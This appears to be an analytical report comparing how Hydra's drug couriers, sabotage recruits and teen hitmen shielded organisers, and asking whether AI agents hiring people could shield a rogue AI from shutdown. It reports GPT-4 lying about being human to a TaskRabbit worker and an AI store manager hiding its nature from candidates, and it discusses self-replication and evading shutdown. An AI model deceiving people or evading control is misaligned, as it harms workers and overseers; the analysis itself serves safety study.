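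But old friends are easier to connect than strangers who know each other only by username. Police who had arrested one founder could look up his neighbours, former colleagues and business partners in ordinary records, without access to their chats. We don't know that they found the others this way. The timing fits, since Kornienko has been on the wanted list since 2024, the year Baykov was arrested, but Baykov may simply have named him. We should also be cautious because a shared address looks much more significant after someone has been accused than before.

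Hydra was also far larger than a group of friends. Investigators say it had 15 divisions, including finance, IT, security and personnel, and registered about a million anonymous cryptocurrency accounts (Kommersant, *В Перми одного из основателей наркоплатформы Hydra осудили на десять лет*, 2026). The accounts may have made the money hard to follow, but someone still had to turn it into rubles. More divisions may also have meant more employees who could tell police about their managers.

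### A forum's exchanges and a parcel in Crimea

Police have since obtained records of cryptocurrency being exchanged for ordinary money. In October 2026 the Interior Ministry said it had detained five alleged moderators of a darknet drug forum since August 2025, and that the organisers of the related drug market had run five cryptocurrency exchanges. Officers obtained data on more than 185,000 transactions, according to RIA Novosti's *В России задержали пять организаторов даркнет-форума по продаже наркотиков* (2026), which does not name the forum or connect it with Hydra.

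An exchange owned by the market is convenient for people who don't want to show identity documents to a legal exchange, but it also puts many customers' records in one place. If each customer had exchanged money once a week for a year, 185,000 transactions would cover about 3,600 people. These customers might include shop owners cashing their profits and couriers cashing their wages.

The records' usefulness to police depends on what they contain. A bank card number would lead to a person, or at least to whoever had lent out the card, while a wallet address and a sum would add little to what the public ledger already shows. The ministry has said it is still looking for the group's other leaders and members. It has not explained how it found the five moderators, and its account does not mention couriers.

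In a much smaller case, a new shop had little separation between its owners and workers. Two men from Moscow rented a flat in Simferopol, Crimea, and began selling drugs on the darknet. They ordered their stock through freight companies and hired a woman to pack the drugs and a man to hide the packages. Police caught all four after intercepting one large delivery, according to Lenta.ru's *В российском регионе онлайн-наркомаркет рухнул после одной посылки* (2026).

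Hiring a courier did not help these owners, because police did not reach them through the courier. The shop used dead drops to avoid sending parcels to its customers, but its own supplies still came as parcels through companies that handle freight for the public. The courier was caught because of one such delivery to the owners. A larger shop might have had a warehouse keeper receive the parcels, but this one had only two employees, so the owners had few people to hide behind.

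### The markets that replaced Hydra

Closing Hydra disrupted the trade for a while. Researchers cited by The Record estimate that darknet market revenue fell from $2.6 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2022, and they attribute much of the drop to Hydra's closure.

These totals allow a rough estimate of how quickly other markets took over. Hydra accounted for about 80 percent of darknet-market transactions in 2021, which would be about $2.1 billion and leave $0.5 billion for the other markets. If Hydra kept up this rate until it closed in early April 2022, and those other markets took in as much as the year before, together they would account for about $1 billion of the 2022 total. That would leave only about $0.3 billion in new business for Hydra's competitors from April to December, when Hydra would have taken in about $1.6 billion had it stayed open.

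On these assumptions, other markets replaced less than a fifth of Hydra's trade during the rest of that year. The true share may have been higher if Hydra was already shrinking, and some buyers presumably went back to buying through private chats, which these figures don't cover. Still, years of arresting couriers had not caused a comparable drop in trade.

A shop that lost a courier could hire another within days. But when Hydra closed, every shop on it lost its ratings and the place where its customers usually found it. Shops and buyers then had to decide which new sites to trust with their money, and some of those sites could have been frauds.

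They had largely managed this by 2023, when Russian darknet markets took in about $1.5 billion, or between 70 and 90 percent of Hydra's annual revenue, depending on which estimate for Hydra is right. By 2024, two of the four large new markets together had about as many shops as Hydra did when it closed, and they still used dead drops.

The trade depended less on a single platform than it had in 2021. If police had seized the servers of one of the four markets in 2024, its shops could have moved to the other three, which were already open and had their own customers.

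## Have organisers elsewhere been shielded by workers recruited online?

Workers recruited online have shielded organisers in other countries too, but less reliably than Hydra's couriers shielded shop owners. Sellers abroad have copied the dead-drop system, and organisers of more serious crimes (sabotage and contract violence) also hire strangers through messaging apps. European police have tried harder to find these organisers than Russian police tried to find shop owners. They have caught many recruiters and some people suspected of ordering killings, but have had much less success when the client was a foreign government.

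### Dead drops outside Russia

Daly and Shortis report that by 2024 dead-drop selling was established in Ukraine, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan and Moldova. Ukrainians had used it for over a decade, and it had become their main way of buying drugs. In Georgia, couriers for shops on the country's main online drug market hid an average of about $35,000 worth of drugs a day in 2020.

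Shops in Ukraine, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan now rely largely on Telegram. They don't need a platform like Hydra, so police cannot close them all by seizing one market's servers.

Daly and Shortis think three conditions make a country more likely to adopt dead drops. Where drug use carries a strong stigma, buyers don't want to be seen with a dealer. Harsh sentences make street dealing more dangerous. And if buyers can't already get drugs reliably by post, they have more reason to try dead drops.

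The seven countries are weak evidence for this theory because they were all once part of the Soviet Union, and Russian sellers could reach them easily. In Georgia, Russians who emigrated after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine set up many of the Telegram channels. Their arrival could have caused much of the recent growth there even if Georgian drug laws had been mild.

South Korea is a better test, since it has strict drug laws but no such ties to Russia. Police in Seoul made over 300 arrests related to online drug sales in August 2023, and said most of the sellers used dead drops. That total doesn't separate shop owners from couriers or buyers, so it shows the method had spread but not whether it protected the owners.

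By 2024, dead-drop selling had also appeared in Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, Greece, Serbia and Sweden. Daly and Shortis are not certain what makes one country more susceptible than another. Answering that would also require studying countries with harsh laws where dead drops have not caught on.

### Saboteurs paid a few hundred euros

European governments blame Russian intelligence for a series of fires, explosions and acts of vandalism since the invasion of Ukraine. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, counted 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026 (*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, 2026). About 95 percent of the perpetrators had no formal connection with Russian intelligence.

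Recruiters found these workers on Telegram and TikTok, in prisons and through friends. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war. Nearly all the recruits wanted money. About half travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those received only a few hundred euros. Committed supporters of the Kremlin often got several thousand, probably because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks.

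Teenage recruits often had no idea who the client was. One group of Russian-backed Telegram channels posed as British right-wing extremists and offered money for videos of vandalism against mosques, so anyone who accepted could have told police only about a group that did not exist. But of the 26 people ICCT identified as having clear pro-Kremlin views, all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

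Others had personal ties to their handlers. In May 2025 a German court began trying three men with dual German and Russian nationality. One of them, Dieter S., had fought for a pro-Russian militia in Ukraine a decade earlier and was still in touch with his former commander, although RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that the case had been described as a textbook example of giving risky work to cheap, casual recruits. Hydra's couriers seldom had a personal contact like this commander to give away.

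The recruits were also less disposable than their nickname, "disposable agents", suggests. Schuurman's *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026) studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times, *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), argues that Russian services hope such agents will progress to more damaging work, as their Soviet predecessors did.

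Recruits are harder to keep ignorant when they work together, and roughly 90 percent of the perpetrators in ICCT's data worked with at least one other person, whereas a Hydra courier could work alone. Using the same people repeatedly also lets investigators connect cases. In September 2024, two pairs of men tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine's army. ICCT attributes both attempts to Russian military intelligence, which used a Colombian intermediary in Spain. The perpetrators had links to other Colombians involved in arson in Poland and the Czech Republic and in a plot in Romania.

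Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old British petty criminal, was recruited through Telegram channels linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner and then found four other young men, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit Disposable Saboteurs in Europe* (2026). Together they set fire to a London warehouse connected to a Ukrainian company. His handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 payment because he had not waited for their final confirmation. ICCT says Earl's group approached Russian intelligence first, which would make him more of a volunteer than a hired stranger.

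### How often did investigators reach the client?

ICCT's figures cannot show how often investigators trace sabotage to Russia, because ICCT includes an incident only when there is enough evidence to blame Russia. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT lists 15 German incidents over four years. Even if all 15 had happened in 2025, they would be less than 5% of that year's suspected attempts.

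Some of the 320 probably had nothing to do with Russia. In most of the others, the client was protected because police did not catch the saboteur. ICCT notes that German authorities rarely identify the perpetrators, so police often had nobody to question, and it made no difference how little the recruit knew.

When police caught recruits, they could sometimes trace the connections a long way. Schuurman found that Russian intelligence officers worked through handlers and intermediaries, in networks that kept their members apart, but sometimes carelessly exposed a direct link to their own service. Schuurman's article, *Russia's low-level agents*, concludes that this limits Moscow's ability to claim ignorance.

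But identifying the service responsible rarely allows police to arrest its officers. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested 11 people linked to a series of provocations, including leaving pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. French authorities blamed Russia. The man who reportedly trained the group was still at large months later. Even if all 11 had known the name of a Russian officer who ordered the work from Moscow, he would have been safe from arrest there.

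Police may also fail to notice that several crimes have the same client. *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that one force may investigate a warehouse fire as arson while another treats the surveillance of a military base as espionage. Kinga Redlowska, quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), says that payments cross borders much faster than legal cooperation does.

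Hiring amateurs also has drawbacks for the client. According to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), Russian intelligence gains scale and saves money by using them but loses competence and secrecy, and authorities have reportedly prevented more attacks than have succeeded. Russia can tolerate these failures better than a drug shop could tolerate losing most of its packages because, as Redlowska says, even a failed attack spreads fear and takes up security services' time.

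### Teenagers hired for violence

Criminal networks, many of them Swedish, use messaging apps to hire young people for shootings, bombings and murders. Police call this "violence-as-a-service". Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, describes four roles in *Vold som handelsvare* (2025). A client orders and pays for the attack, a recruiter finds someone to carry it out, and facilitators supply weapons, transport or a place to stay. The perpetrator often has no connection with the network and may not know the victim or the area.

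Like Hydra's shops, these networks limit what each person knows. Facilitators usually see only part of the plan, which reduces the damage if police catch one of them. Perpetrators often have to send the recruiter a photograph of themselves and their identity documents, which the recruiter can use to threaten them or their families if they try to pull out.

Perpetrators are treated even worse than couriers. Many receive less than they were promised, and some get nothing. Recruiters know that police usually catch perpetrators, but they don't tell recruits this and often give them a fictitious escape plan. A drug shop that routinely cheated its couriers would soon have had trouble keeping its listings stocked, whereas a network that expects to lose a recruit after one or two attacks has less reason to keep its promises.

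In March 2025 Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old Norwegian, flew to England to kill someone for €25,000. He collected his guns from a hiding place in the woods, much as a courier collects a master stash, and did not have to meet the supplier. Police arrested him in his hotel room before the planned killing. A jury convicted him in 2026 on evidence that included messages from his phone, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen ‘hitman’ guilty of UK murder plot*.

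A Norwegian court sentenced a 17-year-old to 14 years for his part in recruiting Natland, and a 16-year-old was awaiting trial. British prosecutors said Natland was working for Foxtrot, a Swedish criminal network with links to the Iranian government. They did not name the person who ordered the killing, and nobody has identified the intended victim. The investigation therefore reached a recruiter and the network, but apparently not the client.

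### Task force GRIMM

Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force called GRIMM in April 2025 to pursue the people behind such attacks. Sweden leads it, and 11 countries now take part. When GRIMM was launched, Riehle (2025) wrote in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* that hiring young people reduced the risk to criminal networks and shielded them from the police.

The results of the first six months, reported in TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*, suggest that recruiters had much less protection than clients:

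| Suspected role | Arrests |
|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 63 |
| Facilitator | 40 |
| Recruiter | 84 |
| Client | 6 |

Clients made up only 3 percent of the arrests, but there are also far fewer of them. If a typical client ordered ten attacks and hired a different person for each, there would be ten perpetrators for every client. The arrests of six clients and 63 perpetrators would then be roughly what we'd expect if both ran the same risk. Ten is a guess, though Spanish police later arrested a man suspected of involvement in about 20 serious violent offences. The comparison is also imperfect because GRIMM was looking for organisers, and ordinary police forces will have caught other perpetrators.

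GRIMM had led to 280 arrests by the end of its first year, and investigators had linked more than 14,000 accounts and 1,417 people to violence for hire, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). That is about ten accounts per person. Some people presumably used many accounts, and other accounts belonged to people police had not yet identified.

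Police caught more senior suspects in 2026. In January, authorities in Iraq arrested a man linked to the Swedish gang Foxtrot. Sweden's police chief described him as very close to Foxtrot's leader and accused him of ordering murders from Iraq (The Local's *Key figure in Sweden's Foxtrot gang seized in Iraq* (2026)). In May, Euronews (2026) reported the arrest of another man, said to be the leader's right-hand man. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that five more suspected organisers and recruiters were arrested in Spain, Morocco and France in August and September.

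### Where the shield failed

| | Dead-drop selling in Russia | Sabotage | Violence for hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could organisers easily replace workers? | Yes, shops hired constantly | Yes, but they used many of them again | Yes, though an arrest could prevent the attack |
| How much skill and trust did the work need? | Little skill; trust with a small stock of drugs | Little for vandalism, more for explosives | Little skill, but close supervision and a supply of weapons |
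| Did police pursue organisers? | Seldom | Yes, but many were in Russia | Yes, in several countries |
| Whom did they reach? | A few shop owners | Recruits, intermediaries and occasionally proof of the client's identity | Many recruiters and some suspected clients |

In all three cases, organisers could find new workers, but this protected them less when the crime was serious enough for police to investigate thoroughly. An officer who found a courier's package had little reason to spend months looking for the shop's owner, but a murder plot is likely to get a team of detectives, even if the person they arrest is easy to replace.

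Inexperienced recruits also needed more supervision than couriers. Kripos says recruiters often direct perpetrators by phone throughout the attack, whereas a courier with a master stash could work for a week with few instructions. Close supervision makes up for a recruit's lack of skill, but it gives police more messages to read and keeps the recruiter involved during the crime.

Recruiters were exposed because they had to approach strangers, often on open social media. Some were teenagers themselves and lived in countries where police could easily arrest them. The clients were usually more careful and further away.

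The arrests of clients do not prove that Russian police could have found Hydra's shop owners by questioning couriers. Kripos says that people who order violence usually belong to established criminal networks, so police may already know who they are and only need to connect them to a particular attack. A Hydra shop owner might have had no criminal record and been known to police only by an account name.

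Organisers could also be safe because of where they lived. Spain, France and Morocco arrested suspects wanted elsewhere. The man arrested in Iraq was accused of crimes there, and as an Iraqi citizen he was unlikely to be sent to Sweden. Russian intelligence officers have the strongest protection, because they work for the government that would have to hand them over.

Sweden's experience suggests that pursuing organisers can reduce violence. The Swedish police's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, counts 280 people arrested abroad on Swedish warrants that year. (GRIMM reported the same number by coincidence.) Such arrests have more than doubled since 2022. Courts have convicted someone in 64 percent of fatal shootings from 2024, compared with 38 percent of those from 2022, even though investigators have had two more years to solve the older cases.

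Shootings fell by 47 percent in 2025, to 158, the lowest number since police began keeping count in 2017, but bombings rose to a record level. Police attribute the fall in shootings partly to long-term work against the people driving the violence, but they also seized weapons and closed about 30 badly run or criminal care homes for young people. More than 60 percent of the shootings that killed or injured someone involved a suspect under 18, a higher share than before, so the networks could evidently still recruit children.

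## Can AI agents hire and direct people for physical tasks?

AI agents can hire and direct people for physical tasks, at least simple ones. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser or email. Agents have hired strangers online for small tasks, and since April 2026 one has hired and managed the staff of a shop in San Francisco. But in the shop and in earlier tests, people supplied the money and stepped in when things went wrong. None of this shows that an agent could run a workforce for months without a human sponsor.

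Shop operators on Hydra directed couriers entirely online, so lacking a body would not prevent an AI agent from doing something similar. The agent would first have to get a stranger to accept a task. It would then have to manage workers who misunderstood instructions, turned up late or cheated, and keep recruiting and paying people for as long as the business lasted. Each step is harder than the one before, and there is weaker evidence that agents can do it.

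### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known example dates from 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a short account of tests by outside researchers. In one test, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help it get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 lied. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* noted at the time that some details of the experiment were unclear.

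ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, later published a fuller record, which shows that the researchers did much of the work. They told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it at 2Captcha, which solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what was on the screen.

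With this help, GPT-4 wrote a clear job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. GPT-4 then tried to log in and encountered another CAPTCHA. It proposed giving the CAPTCHA to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced this proposal with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot and received the answer. When the website presented a second puzzle, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether GPT-4 was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The researchers had supplied the false name, but GPT-4 made up this excuse.

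The worker also solved the second puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review and added a 10 percent tip to the $28.64 bill before going back to enter the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher ended the test there, after GPT-4 had spent about $31.50 without managing to log in to the account.

ARC Evals deliberately allowed this much help to explore abilities just out of reach of the models of the time. In the test, GPT-4 could already place an order and get past an awkward question, but it needed a person's help with a fairly simple setback. The worker also did the job at a computer, so it was not a physical task.

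### Vending machines

Running a shop takes longer and gives an agent more chances to fail. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that partnered with Anthropic on the experiment, did the physical work.

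The AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set goals and approved plans. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, giveaways halved and the shop made money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

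Another Andon Labs vending machine, at the Wall Street Journal, went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the AI into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

An agent that customers can persuade to give away its stock would probably also have trouble with dishonest workers. The vending machine experiment did not test this, because the people who restocked the machines were helping to run it and had no reason to steal.

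### An AI manager with human staff

Andon Labs opened a boutique called Andon Market in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* reports that it had hired three people by August.

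Luna also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. Mona, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

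The baristas could see what was wrong and were willing to say so, but a courier who received bad instructions in a forest would have been less able to correct them and might have kept the drugs.

In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and decided on dismissal only after a person told it to look the policy up (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It had repeatedly warned the employee before recommending dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Andon Labs said that a human manager would probably have reached the same decision sooner (Ynetnews, *AI agent put in charge of human workers*).

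This is evidence that an agent can manage a worker through a problem, although an easy one, since an employee either is in the shop at opening time or isn't. A Hydra shop with several complaints about one courier had the harder job of working out whether the courier was stealing, careless or unlucky. The reminder also matters, because managers have to notice problems that nobody brings to them. Pandey writes that the experiment highlights how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt.

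The business has gone badly. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, Luna reported growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club. When the news site SFGATE visited in September, there were no customers and the shop was losing money fast. Luna still seems to have been in charge when a producer interviewed it and its employees for KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), released in December.

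### Marketplaces where agents can hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people directly. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026. An agent can search for workers, post a job and arrange payment through a software connection, so it doesn't need someone to operate a browser for it, as the researcher did for GPT-4.

Many people signed up, but few got work. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and advertised more than 787,000 profiles by December. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded the 303 job listings publicly visible on February 20. Some were for hundreds of workers, so the listings had 12,049 places in total. Only 295 (2.4 percent) were filled, or about one for every 1,800 of the 539,000 registered workers. The paper also gives a figure of 0.8 percent, which does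 not match its totals.

Few of the filled places can have involved physical work. Two-thirds came from nine listings, mostly for social media campaigns, and more than 90 percent of all listings allowed remote work. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no places filled.

A filled place also doesn't prove that the worker was paid. To see how the site worked, one of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent in a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. The site holds payments in escrow, but this did not help the researcher, who had done the work while applying. A reporter who tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

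By autumn, people were completing at least some physical jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for holding a sign in a square for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but a Hungarian artist had posted the listing to try out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for filming themselves walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes. The listing included no reason for the task.

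Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), a study by Iman YeckehZaare of MIT, examined 779 listings from May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of the 779, 676 were labeled "human" and 72 were labeled as an agent or bot. One rival site had a single listing and another had none.

These labels are unreliable. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 posted through a software connection. People can use those connections too, so the true share of jobs that agents posted on their own could be well above or below the 9 percent estimate based on the labels.

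Some of the February listings look automated. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system, GroundAssist, listed work that involved phoning a public library and sending the answers directly to a computer program. An agent called Clawdia advertised for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out that a human was directing Clawdia, and the listing does not show that anyone made the delivery.

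### Do workers mind, or notice?

Many people will apply for a job that an AI may have posted. The 303 listings in February received at least 30,000 applications. But these applicants had chosen to join a site that advertised itself as a place where AI agents hire humans, so we can't infer much from them about workers in general.

Luna did not tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. This shows that the model would conceal what it was, but not that the candidates would have refused the job had they known. Workers at the shop described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", Ynetnews reports. But one employee who spoke to Pirate Wires in August had worked there since it opened. Having a human employer to rely on probably helped.

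It is unclear how often workers notice that an AI is directing them. The TaskRabbit worker suspected that the client was a robot but accepted its excuse. On RentAHuman, workers cannot trust the label meant to show whether they are dealing with an AI. Hydra's couriers knew their operators only as chat accounts, so they might not have noticed if an operator had been an AI, as long as the directions were right and the pay arrived.

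### Criminal jobs

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that hiring people gives an agent the physical abilities of a human criminal, such as driving a car or moving objects. The paper makes a legal argument about what could happen, and it uses RentAHuman as its example of how an agent might find workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar provide some evidence of attempted misuse. Eight of the February listings were for help creating accounts, apparently for fraud, and four were for someone to pose as another person at work, in one case in job interviews and daily meetings. Some of the account listings came through a software connection.

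Mehta and Deshkumar sorted about 35 listings into six types of abuse, though the total is not a count of crimes. The largest group, "reconnaissance and verification", had 12 listings, including GroundAssist's calls to the library and a request for photographs of a glacier. The clearest cases appear to involve people using software to automate their own fraud. They describe the evidence that agents acted against their users' wishes as only suggestive.

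The site could have caught much of this with little effort. Seven simple screening rules, applied afterwards, flagged 52 listings, only one of which was harmless. The rules worked well partly because the listings were blatant, and a careful criminal could have worded them differently.

### Keeping a workforce without a sponsor

Luna has managed staff for months, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. When the company launched the shop, it said that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

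| What the shop needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Starting money and premises | Andon Labs |
| Job advertisements, interviews and choice of staff | Luna |
| A legal employer and guaranteed wages | Andon Labs |
| Schedules and orders | Luna, with errors |
| Discipline | Luna, after a reminder, with humans reviewing and carrying out the dismissal |
| Enough sales to cover the costs | Nobody, as of September |

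An agent without a sponsor would need an income to keep its staff. Suppose a shop has two full-time employees at $25 an hour, a wage invented for this example. They would cost about $8,700 a month, so $100,000 would run out within a year even if rent and stock were free.

Paying by the task would be cheaper. The median price on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker, so $100,000 would buy 4,000 tasks. An agent that copied Hydra's shops and paid couriers by the drop would not need a lease or permanent employees, but would still need customers and ways to take payments and deal with theft.

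Luna has also worked on a smaller scale than the Hydra shop with 40 couriers. Luna hired three people in more than four months, while the shop had to find about 12 new couriers a month. Recruiting at that rate may not be hard for an agent, since it can interview several applicants at once. Supervising 40 strangers is likely to be harder, especially if nobody reminds the agent of its rules.

Harder tests may come soon. Y Combinator, which has backed RentAHuman, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's live projects and says these projects help the company learn how agents hire workers and recover from failures. Agents may also improve quickly. Project Vend lost money in its first phase and made money in its second, but this was partly because people changed the set-up, so it does not show how well the newer models would have done without those changes.

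Human oversight also makes the existing results harder to interpret. Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its vending machine network was small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. This is a sensible precaution, but staff watching that closely can fix a problem before anyone finds out whether the agent would have fixed it alone.

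## Would hired human workers shield a rogue AI agent from being shut down?

Hired workers would probably do little to keep a rogue AI agent running. If they knew as little as Hydra's couriers did, investigators would not learn much from them. But an agent needs computers, and usually money, to survive, and investigators can look for both without talking to a worker. Copying itself to many computers would protect an agent much better than hiring people would.

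A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside the control of any developer or owner. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. The definition here requires only that nobody controls the system, not that it has human motives.

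The comparison with Hydra is this report's own. None of the work on rogue AI discussed below makes it.

### What has to survive

Hydra needed its administrators, servers and money to keep operating. A rogue AI agent would likewise need its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do), computing power, accounts and funds.

| Part of the core | Hydra | A rogue AI agent |
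|---|---|---|
| Whoever or whatever makes the decisions | The market administrators | A model's weights, while a computer is running them |
| Machines | Servers in Germany | Rented or hijacked computers powerful enough for the model |
| Accounts | A customer account with a data centre | Accounts for hosting, messages and payments |
| Money | Fees, commission and payments held in escrow | Enough to pay for whatever it rents and whomever it hires |

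The biggest difference is in the first row. An administrator is one person whom police can arrest, but a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and seizing one copy would leave the others intact. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model whose weights took up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external drive.

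But an AI with spare copies of its weights could do nothing without a computer to run them. Hydra was similarly inactive after German police seized its servers. Its co-founder Alexey Baykov remained free for two years after the seizure, and the market still did not come back.

An agent that hired people would need far more money than one that only kept itself running. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run the smaller models they tested at $1 to $2 an hour, or at most about $1,500 a month. That is less than a fifth of what the two full-time shop employees in the earlier example would cost.

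### What would it need people for?

A rogue AI agent does not obviously need workers to stay in operation. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the relevant skills with RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the weights onto it and keeping access to it. An agent does all of this through a computer, whereas Hydra needed couriers to physically hide packages.

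People could still be useful for physical tasks. In a personal blog post, *This is How AI Gets Physical*, Huffman (2026) argues that an AI could pay people to commit violence or to make parts for an object whose purpose they don't know. The post gives no example of this happening. The claim is reasonable, but being able to do more in the physical world would not necessarily make an agent harder to shut down.

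Hired workers could also supply a legal identity. RepliBench includes the identity checks that financial services require. In *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, Hetzscholdt (2026) names such checks as one of the two main obstacles for an AI trying to operate independently, along with staying on a computer once it gets there. This is one commentator's reading of the evidence, but it fits AISI's results.

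Whether a hired worker would shield the agent depends on the job. Someone who photographs a building for it is like a Hydra courier, and the agent could lose that person without much harm. Someone who uses their own name to rent the computers it runs on is more like Dmitry Pavlov, whose company allegedly leased Hydra's servers. Police who found the renter would also find the machines, so the renter could not shield the agent from being shut down.

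Hiring couriers also saved Hydra's shop owners from being caught in the street with drugs. An AI agent doesn't need that protection, because it has no body to arrest. If it hires no one, some physical tasks go undone, but investigators have no worker to question and no wages to trace. So unless a task helps the agent survive, hiring someone to do it mostly gives investigators more leads.

### What an AI could do as well as a shop operator

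Much of a shop operator's job would still suit an AI, since couriers dealt only with a chat account and could not have told police whether a person ran it.

An AI would also lack some of the human weaknesses that helped police. Investigators could not offer it a plea deal like Baykov's, and it would have no former neighbours like those who allegedly helped run Hydra.

This advantage is smaller than it seems, because investigators who seized a running copy would also get its files. An agent that manages people for weeks has to store who they are, what it told them and what it owes them, in a form it can read. A Hydra shop operator could have kept some of this in his head and refused to talk. Investigators could also restart the seized copy and question it as often as they liked, though its answers might be false.

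Replacing the operator with an AI would also shorten the chain. A worker who took instructions directly from a rogue agent would be messaging an account that belonged to the core itself, as couriers did in small shops whose owners answered the messages. The agent could abandon that account after an arrest, but the messaging company would still have the agent's traces.

Workers' ignorance might help an agent most before anyone suspected that an AI was involved. Investigators would look for a human organiser, and each wrong theory would delay them. *Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A worker who believed that a foreign government or a criminal gang had hired him would make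 that harder.

### What Hydra had that an AI would lack

For years, Russian police seldom tried to trace Hydra's shops, but a rogue AI agent could not count on the same neglect once people knew about it. In the American exercise, the president's most senior advisers handled the response, whereas a Moscow officer who found a gram of mephedrone had an arrest quota to meet. Police might still leave the agent alone at first, because they have no reason to investigate somebody who pays strangers to run harmless errands.

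The shops also had ways to control workers they had never met. They took deposits and passports, got free reports from buyers, and sometimes hired people to break a thief's fingers. A courier could leave a deposit with some confidence because a shop with thousands of good reviews had a business to lose. A new account would have trouble persuading anyone to leave one.

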